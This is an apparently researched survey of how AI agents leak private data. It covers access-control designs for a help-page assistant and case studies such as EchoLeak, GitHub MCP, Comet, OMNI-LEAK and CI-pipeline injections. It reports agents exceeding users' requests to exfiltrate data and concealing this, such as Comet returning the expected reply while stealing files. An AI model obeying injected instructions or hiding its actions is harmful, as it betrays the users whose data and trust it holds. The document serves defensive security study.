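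In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) counts this attack as an example of the *lethal trifecta*, his term for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. He warns against any agent that has all three. Users often create the combination by connecting several tools, but the Supabase server provided all three by itself. Almost any outgoing channel can leak the private data, including a web request, an image that the software loads, or a link that the user clicks.

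The assistant on a public help page always has two of the three, because it reads what strangers type and sends them replies. The shop can therefore avoid combining all three only by limiting the assistant's access to private data.

Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) stresses that General Analysis had given a demonstration and that no customer had reported a leak through the MCP server. It also denies that the server bypasses the database's row-level rules. This is only narrowly true, because the database did apply its rules, but they exempt the key Cursor was using. Supabase acknowledges that the server ran with higher privileges in this case.

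Supabase tried to protect the model by wrapping query results in warnings not to follow commands embedded in them, and experimented with classifiers that look for dangerous text. Both reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. The company now advises developers never to connect an agent to production data, but to give it a test database or anonymized records instead.

Supabase also recommends a read-only mode, which runs every query as a database user without write permission. This would have prevented Cursor from copying the tokens into the ticket, but Cursor could still have read them and sent them out through another tool with internet access. Willison considers even a read-only connection an enormous risk.

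A test database is sensible for a developer building an application, but it doesn't help the shop, because its help page has to answer questions about real orders.

### Four designs for the help page

The shop can organise the page in at least four ways:

| Design | Data the answering model receives | Mallory's question about order 4471 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent that retrieves and answers | Any order | The agent may reply with Ana's order |
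| Retrieval filtered by the requester's rights | Mallory's orders and public pages | The search finds nothing |
| A service that returns fixed fields | The status and delivery date of Mallory's orders | The service returns "not found" |
| A private draft with a release step | Only what the release step approves, if a model words the final reply | The result depends on the release check |

When one agent both retrieves private data and answers the public, the only protection is an instruction to the model, as in Quarkslab's first two versions. Tests can make this design look safer than it is. *MemArena* (2026) measured whether assistants with access to someone's personal history withheld protected facts from people who shouldn't receive them. When the assistants withheld a fact, they did so because they hadn't retrieved it, not because they had applied a permission. In one system, the keyword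 search left the conversation containing the secret out of its top ten results for 76.7% of 73 questions. With a better search engine, that assistant would presumably have leaked more.

The filtered design changes the search. Many help pages use *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which software searches a collection for passages relevant to the question and puts them in the model's prompt. The search ranks passages by relevance and pays no attention to who is asking. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, write the result of a safe search as

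{ d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit }

D is the collection, d is a document in it, q is the question, θ is the minimum relevance, and P is the policy that permits or denies user u access to d. Ana's order is highly relevant to Mallory's question, but the policy denies Mallory access, so the order never enters the prompt. In tests of a system shared by several organisations, searches without the policy check exposed another organisation's data in 98–100% of attempts, and adding the check eliminated these leaks. Both researchers work for Red Hat and tested an open-source framework that includes their design.

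Some information can still get out. If the page shows "you may not see this order" for 4471 and "no such order" for an unused number, Mallory learns which numbers exist, so the shop should show the same message for both. Labels can also be too coarse. If the courier swapped two parcels, a note in Mallory's own order may contain Ana's address. As Arceo and Narsing point out, a filter controls the prompt and not what the model learned in training. It can't protect past orders if the shop trained its model on them.

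In the fixed-field design, the answering model has no access to the database or the document collection. It can only send an order number to a small service, which takes the customer's identity from the login and returns something like this:

```
{ "status": "shipped", "expected": "2026-10-09" }
```

This limits the damage from a programming mistake. If the developers forget to check who owns an order, Mallory can learn when Ana's parcel will arrive, but not what is in it or where it is going. With four possible statuses and fourteen possible dates, a reply can have only 56 values. She could still try every order number and collect the status of each order, so the service also needs a limit on requests.

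A single free-text field removes the limit on content. If the service also returns the courier's note, the reply will include "left with the neighbour at number 12". The developers will feel pressure to add such fields because customers ask questions that the fixed fields can't answer.

The fourth design suits replies that need more context. Suppose the courier swapped Mallory's parcel with Ana's, and Mallory complains that she received the wrong one. A drafting agent reads both orders and the courier's records, and saves its draft where customers can't see it. The release step then determines what information Mallory receives. She may learn that her parcel went to another customer, but not who that customer is.

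A person can release the draft, or code can if the draft has a fixed structure. In that case the agent fills in a template and identifies the source record for each value, and the code checks whether Mallory may see that record. When she asks about order 4471, every value comes from Ana's record, so the code rejects the draft. The code should look up the values itself, because an agent that has read a malicious ticket could attribute Ana's address to Mallory's record.

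The code can't do much about text that the agent writes freely, which is how secrets got past DelegateGuard in public code-review comments. Tran-Truong and colleagues conclude that wherever outsiders can see the output, permissions need to be combined with an explicit decision to release data, which security researchers call declassification, and a check on the content.

*Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 118 studies on protecting retrieval systems. It includes a design in which the model that reads protected documents doesn't see the customer's question. This makes it harder for Mallory to steer the draft with the wording of her question.

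### Filters before and after the model

An agent that reads everything can leak private facts even if a filter scans its answers, though this design is simpler than separating retrieval from answering. Liu and colleagues tested such a filter on 192 documents from Wikipedia and scientific papers. It removed short word sequences that also occurred in a protected document, and reduced the copying of longer passages to zero. But an attacker who could ask three questions, and adapt each one to the previous reply, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from the model Qwen3-8B. The figure was only 3.3% after one question, so a test with single questions would have missed most of the leakage.

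That filter was meant to stop copying. A filter that looked for names and addresses would catch more of Ana's data, but Mallory could get around it by asking whether order 4471 contains a pram. The answer "yes" contains no name or address to detect, although it may reveal the most private fact in the record. She could also ask for the address in another language or with the letters reversed.

A language model can judge the answer in place of a word filter. *ARBITER* (2025) uses one to decide whether questions and answers suit the user's role in a company. When it checked only the answers, its accuracy with DeepSeek-R1 was 52%, compared with 42–46% for various models without a filter. Checking questions as well worked much better, but Liu and colleagues report that the complete system scored 0.89 on a measure that combines missed violations and false alarms, while a simple filter with fixed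 rules scored 0.93 to 0.94.

Willison distrusts products that claim to stop 95% of attacks, a rate he considers a failing grade in web security. If each of Mallory's attempts has an independent 5% chance of success, she needs an average of 20 attempts to succeed, and she can type 20 questions in a few minutes.

A filter can also run after the search but before the model sees the results. This protects the prompt, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates it insufficient alone. The database has already returned the forbidden passages, so only the filter keeps them from the model. *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (2026) shows that if a database computes the full result of a query and then removes what the user may not see, the time this takes can reveal what it removed. For example, if Mallory searches for prams that the shop sent to Ana's street,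 she gets an empty list whether or not there was such an order, but the list may take slightly longer to arrive if there was one to remove. The paper calls filtering after the query fundamentally flawed for databases that accept complex queries.

Published figures on filters that check permissions after the search seem to conflict. A study that Liu and colleagues cite found that systems with such filters exposed unauthorized text in 86.1% of queries. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) found no forbidden items in the model's prompts. The two studies may be counting different things, since text can reach the software around the model without reaching the prompt.

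Late filters can also make answers worse. If the search returns the ten most relevant passages and nine belong to other customers, the model gets one passage, even if Mallory's own records contain five more that ranked lower. A search that applies permissions before ranking doesn't have this problem. In *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, a search without permission checks put forbidden items in 82% of 100,000 prompts. Applying permissions before ranking kept all of these out and found more of the material that users were entitled to. The share of such material in the top five results rose by about 30 percentage points, because other people's records no longer took up those places.

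In that experiment, filtering after the search found just as much, but each search fetched 20 items and there were only eight irrelevant ones to deal with. Arceo and Narsing warn that filtering after the search finds less as the collection grows, and recommend databases that can apply permissions during the search.

### Summaries, caches and indexes

Even a correct filter depends on correct labels, and data tends to lose its labels when software processes it. Suppose the assistant summarizes fifty complaints about late parcels, including Ana's, and saves the summary among the public help articles. Only Ana and the staff could read her complaint, but the summary is a new document and gets its permissions from where the assistant saved it. When Mallory asks about delays, the search can return the summary without breaking any rule.

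A safe default is that only people who may read every source may read the result:

readers(summary) = readers(source 1) ∩ readers(source 2) ∩ … ∩ readers(source n)

For the fifty complaints, this leaves only the staff. Software can apply the rule if it records which sources went into each result.

*Lineage-Aware Memory Governance* (2026) simulated company departments that store query results in a shared memory. When the memory checked only a result's own content, departments received results derived from sensitive columns they had no right to query. When it also checked the source columns, these leaks stopped, but departments could reuse fewer results. The simulation involved no language model. The loss of reuse is the more useful finding, since the source check was designed to block these leaks.

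Caches cause a simpler version of the problem. To save money, the help page may store the answer to "Where is my parcel?" and reuse it for the next person who types the same words. If Ana asked first, Mallory receives Ana's answer. The cache has to store the customer's identity with each answer, or keep only answers that came entirely from public pages.

A conversation can also retain private records. If Ben takes over Mallory's chat, opens Ana's order to compare it with Mallory's, and then hands the chat back to the assistant, Ana's record may remain in the history that the model receives. The assistant's token again has only Mallory's rights, but the assistant doesn't need to fetch a record that is already in the prompt. Arceo and Narsing therefore want the server to check permissions at every turn, not only when it first retrieves something.

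Search indexes can keep private data after the shop has deleted the original. Many indexes store each passage as a *vector*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and attackers who obtain the vectors can train a model to reconstruct some of the text. Liu and colleagues cite research that found that one common kind of index keeps deleted vectors until someone rebuilds it. Mallory can't reach the vectors through the help page, so the main risk is that someone breaks into the database or its operator misuses it. If Ana asks the shop to erase her data, the shop has to remove it from the index as well as delete the order.

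Labels can also be missing from the start. Liu and colleagues removed the permission labels from 12.5% of documents and had the search treat unlabelled documents as unrestricted. Models then copied protected text in 9.4% to 12.5% of cases. The search should treat unlabelled documents as private, although this will prevent some customers from finding unlabelled public pages.

### OMNI-LEAK: a leak despite access control

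Filtered retrieval protects Ana when Mallory makes the request, but it protects her less when Ben does, because he is allowed to see every order. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation with several agents. An orchestrator sends questions to a database agent and can tell a notification agent to send e-mails. The database has a public table about employees and a private table with their social security numbers. The database agent can use the private table only when the person asking is allowed to see it, so anyone else can't get the numbers, however they word the question.

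The attacker goes through a colleague who does have the right:

1. The attacker puts an instruction in the public table, in the field for a department's name.
2. A privileged colleague asks a harmless question, such as which department Mark works in.
3. The database agent reads the instruction and fetches the social security numbers, which it may do in this colleague's session.
4. Its reply leads the orchestrator to request an e-mail to the attacker's address.
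5. The notification agent sends it.

The researchers wrote ten attacks, each in one version for an attacker who knows the structure of the database and another for one who doesn't. They combined these with five harmless questions and three sizes of database, and repeated each combination ten times, which makes 3,000 runs per model. They counted an attack as successful only if the correct data reached the correct address. The table gives the average number of questions per leak when the attacker doesn't know the structure:

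| Model | Small database | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18 | 20 | 14 |
| GPT-4.1 | 42 | 34 | 56 |
| o4-mini | no leak | no leak | no leak |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | no leak | no leak | no leak |

Knowing the structure helped only a little. It gave o4-mini's attackers a single success in 1,500 runs, and Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all 3,000.

In another test, Naik and colleagues removed the notification agent and had the attacker's text ask for the private data to be copied into the public table, much as in the Supabase attack. Claude Sonnet 4 leaked data about once in 78 questions with the small database. The researchers suggest that its training may have made it avoid suspicious e-mail addresses, but they didn't test this. A perfect score against one way of getting data out is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist another.

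The success of attacks depended most on which model read the data. With Claude Sonnet 4 as orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini as the other agents, attacks succeeded about once in 6 to 16 questions. With the roles reversed, they succeeded at most once in 84 questions. GPT-4.1 mini rephrased the malicious instruction in its reply, so the suspicious wording never reached the orchestrator.

These models are from 2025, and newer ones may well resist the same ten attacks. But real attackers can adapt their text, which the researchers didn't do. The researchers estimate that a success rate of 1 in 500 could expose a company of 100 people within five days, assuming that everyone asks one question a day that touches the planted text and that everyone is allowed to see the private table. If only ten people are allowed to see it, it would take about 50 days.

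Naik and colleagues recommend filters and monitors at every step between agents. Removing access from sessions that don't need it is a firmer protection. Finding out where Mark works doesn't require social security numbers, so the task's part of the intersection rule would exclude the private table. If Ben's session can access only the order he asked about, Mallory's ticket can't make the assistant fetch Ana's order.

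### Worse answers, delays and extra copies

One drawback of these controls is that the assistant can no longer give some answers. *Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL* (2026) measured this for models that write database queries. Its method prevents the model from producing queries that use forbidden columns, and no open model leaked when using it on two benchmarks. A simpler method, which rejected bad queries and had the model try again, also reached zero leaks in one case, but almost entirely by refusing. It recovered a usable answer for only 1.14% of the refusals, while the new method recovered 72–88% with two Qwen models and 37–58% with a DeepSeek model. A low leak rate is therefore hard to interpret without a figure for useful answers.

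Checking permissions takes little time if the database can use its indexes. Arceo and Narsing describe the extra delay in their system as negligible. Baig and colleagues had a slow query when a manager had access to many hotels and the database had to compare each row with a list. One way of writing the comparison prevented the database from using its index, which made the query 57 times slower. Another restored the speed, but only for tables with an index on the hotel number. Having a person release each answer takes far longer, so the shop might do that for complaints and answer questions about delivery dates automatically.

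The strictest separation gives each group of users its own index, so a search can't return anything from another group's. This works for a few departments but means storing shared documents several times. Copying the rest of the system too takes even more hardware. If a software company hosts 200 shops and offers three models, separate installations need 600 model servers, while shared servers behind a permission filter need three, plus any extra to handle traffic.

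Permissions stored in a shared index can go out of date. The index keeps a copy of them with every passage so that it can filter quickly, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that a policy change means updating all the copies. If Ben moves to the warehouse and the update runs at night, he can still search customers' complaints until then. The shop can avoid this by looking up his current role when he searches and storing in the index only facts that rarely change, such as which customer a complaint belongs to.

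Visitors who haven't logged in have no rights for the assistant to inherit beyond reading public pages, but many of them want to know where their parcel is. Shops often accept an order number and a postcode as proof. A neighbour knows the customer's postcode and might see the order number on a parcel, so these details should unlock only fixed fields such as the status, not the contents or the address.

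Some public questions also depend on private data. If Mallory asks how long deliveries to her region usually take, the answer comes from thousands of other people's orders. An average over all of them reveals almost nothing about Ana. But if the assistant can compute any statistic on request, Mallory can ask how many prams the shop has sent to Ana's village, ask again a day later, and learn from the difference that someone there has just bought one.

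Researchers have tried to limit such inferences with *differential privacy*, which adds random noise to results. Its parameter ε limits the change that one person's data can make to the probability of any answer to a factor of roughly e^ε. One system in the survey by Liu and colleagues answers hundreds of questions at an ε of about 10, and permanently stops using a document once that document's privacy allowance is used up. Since e^10 is about 22,000, the guarantee is weak for someone with a single sensitive order.

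For a help page, deciding in advance which statistics to publish is usually easier. Ben can approve a list of large regions once, and the shop can then calculate the average delivery time for each region every night and save the results as a public page. The assistant can then answer Mallory's question without access to orders.

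## Are correct credentials enough? What the incidents show

Most ways to keep Ana's order from Mallory check the requester's rights. People who hold the identity view expect most of the harm from agents to disappear once every call carries those rights and no others. Kale disputes this in SC Media with the example of a user who asks an agent to summarize a PDF that contains hidden instructions. In the same session, the agent changes a customer's e-mail address to one an attacker controls and triggers a password reset. Every token is narrow, short-lived and valid, and the delegation chain is intact. Checking these credentials shows who is making the request, but not whether the user asked for it.

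A defender of the identity view could reply that Kale's tokens can't have been very narrow. A token for reading one PDF doesn't permit a change of address, so the call would fail under the intersection rule. The example works only if the token covered everything the agent does for this user. Tokens that broad are likely in practice, because it is hard to turn typed requests into permissions.

Kale wants services to check both identity and intent, so the two sides disagree mainly about how much correct credentials alone can prevent. Nine cases that companies and researchers disclosed in 2025 and 2026 provide some evidence.

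### Two missing checks and a theft

Asana, which makes work-planning software for teams, released an MCP server on 1 May 2025. On 4 June it found a bug that could have let the server's users see other organisations' data, and took the server offline. The data included comments and uploaded files, and Asana estimated that the bug affected about 1,000 customers, according to Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025). No attacker took part, and UpGuard (2025) found no indication that anyone had viewed another organisation's data. But Asana asked customers to check what they had retrieved and delete anything that wasn't theirs, so it apparently couldn't rule out that someone had.

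The users' own logins were presumably valid. Lyons notes in The Register that Asana's incident report doesn't explain the coding error. *Asana AI Incident*, a reconstruction by one security vendor, Adversa AI, attributes the error to the server reusing stored answers without checking again which organisation was asking. That would make the server a confused deputy, like a help page that gives Mallory the stored answer to Ana's question.

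ServiceNow sells software that companies use to manage support requests and internal records. In October 2025 the security company AppOmni reported that a stranger could act as any user of a customer's system if they knew that user's e-mail address. Outside agents connected using a fixed secret that was the same for every customer. ServiceNow's software linked anyone who presented the correct secret to whichever account matched the e-mail address they supplied, without requiring a password or a second factor to confirm who they were.

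AppOmni considered the impersonation alone a small risk, because the replies went to an address that the attacker didn't control. An AI agent made it much worse, since it could complete several steps without the attacker seeing any reply. In the demonstration, an example agent included with the product created a new administrator account. ServiceNow fixed the flaw within a week and removed that agent. Security Boulevard's *AppOmni Surfaces BodySnatcher AI Agent Security Flaw Affecting ServiceNow Apps* (2026) reports no known use by attackers, and the public vulnerability record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-12420*, lists exploitation as "none".

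In the largest case, the attacker did not need to manipulate a model. Drift is an AI chat agent from Salesloft, and many customers had connected it to Salesforce. From 8 to 18 August 2025, an attacker used stolen Drift tokens to export large volumes of data from many Salesforce accounts, then searched the data for passwords and keys to other systems (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google). The attacker also used tokens from Drift's e-mail connection to read a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on 20 August.

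Srinivasan and Rao give a figure of 700 organisations for this theft. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, so the figure is better read as an upper estimate of those Google had identified than as a count of confirmed victims. The thief used valid tokens and also had refresh tokens, so limiting access tokens to five minutes would have done little on its own to stop the theft. Binding both kinds of token to a key would have stopped it, unless the key had leaked too.

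Okta's *Threat Research* says that static tokens are the first thing many attackers look for after breaking into a system. Okta sells identity software and so has a commercial interest in this claim, but the attacker's search for more keys in the Drift case supports it.

### A stranger's text in a legitimate user's session

Correct credentials helped far less in *GitHub MCP Exploited* (Invariant Labs, May 2025), a demonstration staged with repositories made for the purpose. A user has connected Claude Desktop to his GitHub account, which contains a public repository and several private ones. He asks the agent to look at the open issues in the public repository, where anyone can file one. Hidden instructions in one issue lead the agent to read the private repositories and publish what it finds in a public pull request, including the user's salary and his plan to move to South America.

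The agent used the user's own account and had valid access to every repository it touched. Invariant Labs found no flaw in the GitHub server's code, so GitHub can't fix the problem alone. By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call, but many users choose to always allow them.

A token limited to the public repository would have prevented the leak. Invariant Labs considers such tokens helpful but often too rigid, and proposes limiting an agent to one repository per session, a rule its own product can enforce. Enforcing this rule requires checking the repository named in each call. *Exfil through an approved tool* points out that a list of approved tool names would have let every call through, because the user had approved every tool.

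Narrower tokens would have helped less against EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using the e-mails and files they can read. Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe the attack in *EchoLeak*. An attacker sends an employee an e-mail with instructions that look like ordinary business text. When the employee later asks Copilot about something confidential, Copilot also retrieves the attacker's e-mail and follows its instructions, putting the confidential information into the web address of an image in its answer. The program that displays the answer then sends the information to the attacker when it tries to load the image, without the employee clicking on anything.

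Copilot had the right to read all of this on the employee's behalf. The employee had asked for the confidential information, so a token limited to this task would still have given access to what leaked. A gate on tool calls could also have missed the leak, because Copilot made no call to send a message. Microsoft restricted the addresses from which images could load, but the attack went through one of its own services, which was on the allowed list.

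Aim Security found the flaw and reported it in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it in May and said it had no evidence that attackers had used the flaw. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to steal data from a product in use, which is true only if a proof of concept counts.

They recommend keeping outside e-mail apart from internal documents, for example by putting tags around outside text and telling the model not to follow commands between them, but this still relies on the model to obey. Microsoft has reportedly added options that stop Copilot from using outside e-mail in certain contexts, which separates the two more firmly but leaves Copilot without information it might need. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) records another flaw of this kind, exploitable through a prepared link, which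 Microsoft patched in August 2026.

Perplexity's browser Comet has an agent that works in any website the user is logged in to. In March 2026, Zenity (2026) disclosed a set of flaws in Comet that it called PleaseFix. When the user asks the agent to accept a calendar invitation, text in the invitation can make the agent send out files from the user's computer or steal passwords through the user's password manager. While stealing files, the agent still gives the user the expected reply. According to The Decoder, the agent uses the password manager while the user has it unlocked, so the attacker doesn't need to find a flaw in the password manager.

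The sessions were genuine here as well, and the recorded cases are demonstrations. Help Net Security's *The vulnerability that turns your AI agent against you* reports that Perplexity fixed the underlying problem in the browser before Zenity published. But The Decoder says users have to switch on some of the fixes themselves, which leaves the default settings exposed. Narrow tokens are hard to apply to a browser agent because logging in to a website usually lets the browser do everything the user may do there.

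### When a stranger starts the agent

The three users above started the tasks themselves and were authorized to access the data. Some agents start work when a stranger submits something, and in those cases it isn't obvious who the requester is.

Microsoft's Copilot Studio lets companies build their own agents. In 2025 the security company Capsule found that text entered in a SharePoint form could override such an agent's instructions and make it send data out through a connected e-mail action. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-21520*, confirms that an attacker needed no login to view sensitive information. Microsoft patched the flaw in January 2026, and CSO Online (2026) reported it in April along with a similar finding in Salesforce's Agentforce. Adversa AI's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Agent Security Risks* notes that the product's controls detected the transfer but didn't block it.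 Claw Times says data could still leak after the patch, but this hasn't been independently confirmed.

The agent used its own valid connections. If it was working for the company, which had the right to send the data, only the instruction was wrong. But if the form started the run, the only requester was the person who filled it in. An agent with only that person's rights couldn't have read customer records, so this agent would have had excess authority.

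The same ambiguity affects build pipelines, the automatic jobs that test and publish software. In some projects, an agent that holds credentials for the repository reviews whatever outsiders submit. Elad Meged of Novee Security tested such agents in the default configurations of three vendors, and Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* summarizes his findings. An agent leaks secrets through a series of decisions that each look reasonable alone. It takes commands from a submitted bug report, gets approval to run them because they only read data, and posts the output publicly by default.

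Anthropic's pipeline leaked secrets this way. In Google's, the software didn't enforce a restriction when the command ran, and Google's advisory has the highest possible severity score. In OpenAI's Codex, a later stage treated an earlier stage's output as trusted. Anthropic patched each vulnerability that Meged reported and paid him for the findings, but in the last round he still recovered secrets by a route that none of the fixes had blocked.

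In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) tried eleven attack scenarios on five workflows from four AI providers. They ran the real workflows in temporary repositories instead of simulating the tool calls. Two attacks that used configuration files also worked on GitLab and Hugging Face, so the weakness isn't limited to GitHub. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) examined 1,033 AI-assisted building blocks for pipelines and found a second attack route, in which the agent's output influences a later script. Narrowing the agent's token does little against this, because the script runs with its own rights.

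In February 2026 an attacker apparently used such a weakness outside a test. Cline, a coding agent, had a Claude-based assistant that sorted new issues on GitHub. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, an unknown person reportedly obtained a credential for publishing Cline's software by using prompt injection against this assistant and exploiting a weakness in storage that pipeline jobs shared. The credential was still valid on 17 February, when someone used it to release an unauthorized version.

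That version installed OpenClaw, a separate and legitimate AI agent, without asking. Rizwan (2026), writing for Cline in *Post-mortem*, reports that it was available for about eight hours and contained no malicious code, and that the company found no evidence that user data was exposed. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads. Downloads include repeat and automated installations, so fewer machines may have been affected than the title suggests.

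Both sides can cite this case, because an injected instruction gave the attacker a way in and a long-lived token made the release possible. According to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*, Cline fixed both problems by removing the sorting assistant and replacing the stored publishing token with credentials that the pipeline obtains when it runs.

### The nine cases against four controls

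The table shows which controls would have stopped each case if set up correctly. These judgments are inferences from the published accounts, and none of the companies or researchers involved has endorsed them. "Requester's rights" means the service verifies who started the task and checks that person's rights. "Narrow" tokens cover only the task and may also be bound to a key. "In part" means the control would have limited the damage or blocked only some versions of the attack.

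| Case | On record | Requester's rights | Narrower or shorter tokens | Gate on values | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asana | Exposure, no known viewing | Yes | No | No | No |
| ServiceNow | Demonstration | Yes | In part | In part | No |
| Salesloft Drift | Mass data theft | No | Yes, if key-bound | No | No |
| GitHub MCP | Demonstration | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EchoLeak | Demonstration | No | No | In part | Yes |
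| Comet | Demonstration | No | In part | In part | In part |
| Copilot Studio | Demonstration | Depends | In part | Yes | Yes |
| Three vendors' pipelines | Demonstration | Depends | In part | In part | Yes |
| Cline | Unauthorized release | Depends | In part | In part | Yes |

Some entries are debatable. The Drift thief called Salesforce directly, so those calls would have bypassed a gate in front of the chat agent, though Salesforce itself could have limited bulk exports. A short-lived publishing credential would have made the attack on Cline harder, but someone who can run code inside the publishing job can use a fresh credential before it expires. Comet is rated only "in part" for separation because an agent that works by clicking on a screen can be misled by what the screen shows.

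The identity view relies on the first two controls, which would have stopped Asana, ServiceNow and Drift. They would also have stopped the GitHub leak if someone had chosen the right repository for the task, and the three cases marked "depends" if the stranger counts as the requester. The total is three to seven of the nine, depending on who the requester is and what the task covers. Someone has to specify both before a token can carry them.

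EchoLeak and Comet show that correct credentials alone don't make an agent safe. In both, the right person was logged in and the agent stayed within that person's rights. The weaker claim, that correct credentials would prevent most of the harm, is better supported. Of the three cases that had effects outside a researcher's test, credential controls would have stopped two, including by far the most damaging. Separating retrieval from answering would have stopped neither of those two, because they involved no untrusted text.

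Proof of intent also has gaps. Kale's signed record would have blocked the public pull request in the GitHub case, because the user had asked only to look at issues. It would probably not have stopped EchoLeak, because the employee asked a question and Copilot answered it. When a stranger's form or bug report starts the agent, there is no user request to sign. The company would have to write down in advance what such a run is for, which amounts to setting a ceiling on the task.

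An attacker may also be able to fake the signal that a user requested an action. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes research by Manifold Security on Claude for Chrome, an assistant that runs built-in tasks when the user clicks. The software didn't check whether a click was real, so another browser extension could forge one and have Claude read the user's e-mail. A signature on the request wouldn't have helped if the software had signed the forged click.

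Kale cites one measurement in favour of checking actions before they take effect. A framework called VIGIL reduced the success rate of attacks by more than 22% compared with the best earlier defences of its type. He doesn't give the remaining success rate, so we can't tell from this figure how much of the gap such checks would close.

### A sample made mostly of demonstrations

The nine cases may include too many injections and too few plain failures of access control. Six are demonstrations by researchers, who don't choose their targets at random. Most of those who found the flaws work for companies that sell protection for agents, and a new kind of attack attracts more attention than a missing permission check. Constantin counted four separate attacks on agents that research teams published within about ten days in July 2026, and the Supabase attack and CoreBreak also came from researchers.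 A company that finds an ordinary fault in its own connector can often repair it without telling anyone. Asana's case became public because the company notified its customers.

But successful injections may also go unnoticed. Drift's attacker deleted the records of some queries, yet the logs survived and investigators could trace the activity to the stolen tokens. An injected agent, by contrast, uses the right user's credential, often while that user is working. EchoLeak's e-mail contained an instruction to Copilot not to mention the e-mail, and Comet's users received the reply they expected. A vendor finding no evidence of injection is therefore somewhat reassuring, but much less so than finding no evidence that a stolen password was used.

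Responsible disclosure also reduces recorded harm, because the vendor usually fixes the flaw before attackers learn of it. A flaw shown in a harmless demonstration could have led to theft if an attacker had found it first.

Counting entries in public databases doesn't solve the problem. The AI Incident Database lists a staged attack, Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), alongside the reports on Cline's real release. A language model wrote the summary for the OECD monitor's entry on Comet, *Zero-Click Prompt Injection in Perplexity's Comet AI Browser Enables Credential Theft* (2026). Such entries help people find cases, but their number depends heavily on press coverage.

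Even without these biases, nine cases would be too few to estimate how often the requester's rights are irrelevant to an injection. They were plainly irrelevant in three of the nine (GitHub, EchoLeak and Comet). If the nine were a random sample, the true share could still be anywhere between about 7% and 70%, at 95% confidence. Estimating it to within ten percentage points would require roughly 100 randomly chosen incidents.

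### What incident reports would need to contain

Those 100 reports would have to include details that companies now often leave out. Asana's didn't explain the fault, and the entries marked "depends" could be settled if the reports identified the requester. A useful report would answer at least these questions:

- Who or what started the task, and what had they asked for?
- Whose text had the model read before it acted?
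- Whose credential did the software present, what did it permit, and how old was it?
- Which service checked the requester's rights, if any did?
- Where did the recipient, amount or file in the harmful call come from?
- Did the action cause harm, fail, or take place in a test?

The last answer would let a database count thefts separately from demonstrations. The other answers would show which controls could have applied. Companies should also record attacks that a control blocked. Otherwise the statistics will include only cases where protection failed and omit a shop whose order service refuses Mallory every day.

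Estimating how often attacks succeed also requires a count of ordinary use. *GH-AWTrace* (2026) provides one for GitHub's agentic workflows, linking 25,014 of them to 4,112,526 runs. Logs with content are available for 562,877 of those runs (about 14%). If researchers searched all of these logs and found no successful injection, they could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about one run in 190,000 contained one. This assumes that the logs are representative and that the search would have caught every case.

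Vendors and their customers hold the equivalent records for office assistants such as Copilot, and these records contain private e-mail and documents. An outside auditor could examine a random sample of runs under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the totals. The auditor would need to see both what the user asked and what the agent did, because EchoLeak would look normal in a log that recorded only whether credentials were valid.

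## Who should decide that a call is allowed: fixed rules, generated rules, the model or a person

Tokens, gates and data labels can only enforce limits that someone has chosen. If Ben asks the assistant to refund the justified tickets, the shop has to decide which tickets are justified. An administrator can write rules beforehand, or software can draft rules from Ben's request. The shop can also rely on the model's training, or ask Ben.

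### Rules that an administrator writes

Mallory can't influence a rule that existed before she wrote her ticket. The shop can read the rule, test it and show it to an auditor, and it always gives the same result for the same call. These are the arguments for ScopeGate's fixed policies, and an experiment on a different problem, leaked secrets, supports them. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models that held secrets against an attacking agent that changed its approach over hundreds of rounds. Across nine configurations and more than 20,000 attacks, every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that held was ordinary code that checked each answer before delivery, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. But code can search for a secret because the developer knows what the secret looks like, and it can't pick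 out an unjustified refund in the same way because that looks like any other refund.

The drawback of fixed rules is the work of writing them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers published for the Model Context Protocol between November 2024 and February 2026. The shop needs only a few of them, but a general office assistant may connect to Slack, which has 247 operations in the collection that Zhu, Tseng and colleagues assembled in *MiniScope* (2025).

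Writing one rule for every task saves work, but the two such rules that Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) tested in *Contextual Agent Security* were either too strict or too loose. Their agent handled files and e-mail on a Linux machine. They gave it 20 tasks, such as backing up important files, and averaged the results of five trials. Without any rule, the agent completed 14.0 tasks. With a rule against all changes, it completed none, because every task involved writing something. With a rule that allowed everything except deletion, it completed 12.2, but the rule did not stop it from obeying a planted e-mail that told it to forward security reports. Both rules are crude extremes, and an administrator who wrote a separate rule for each task would presumably do better.

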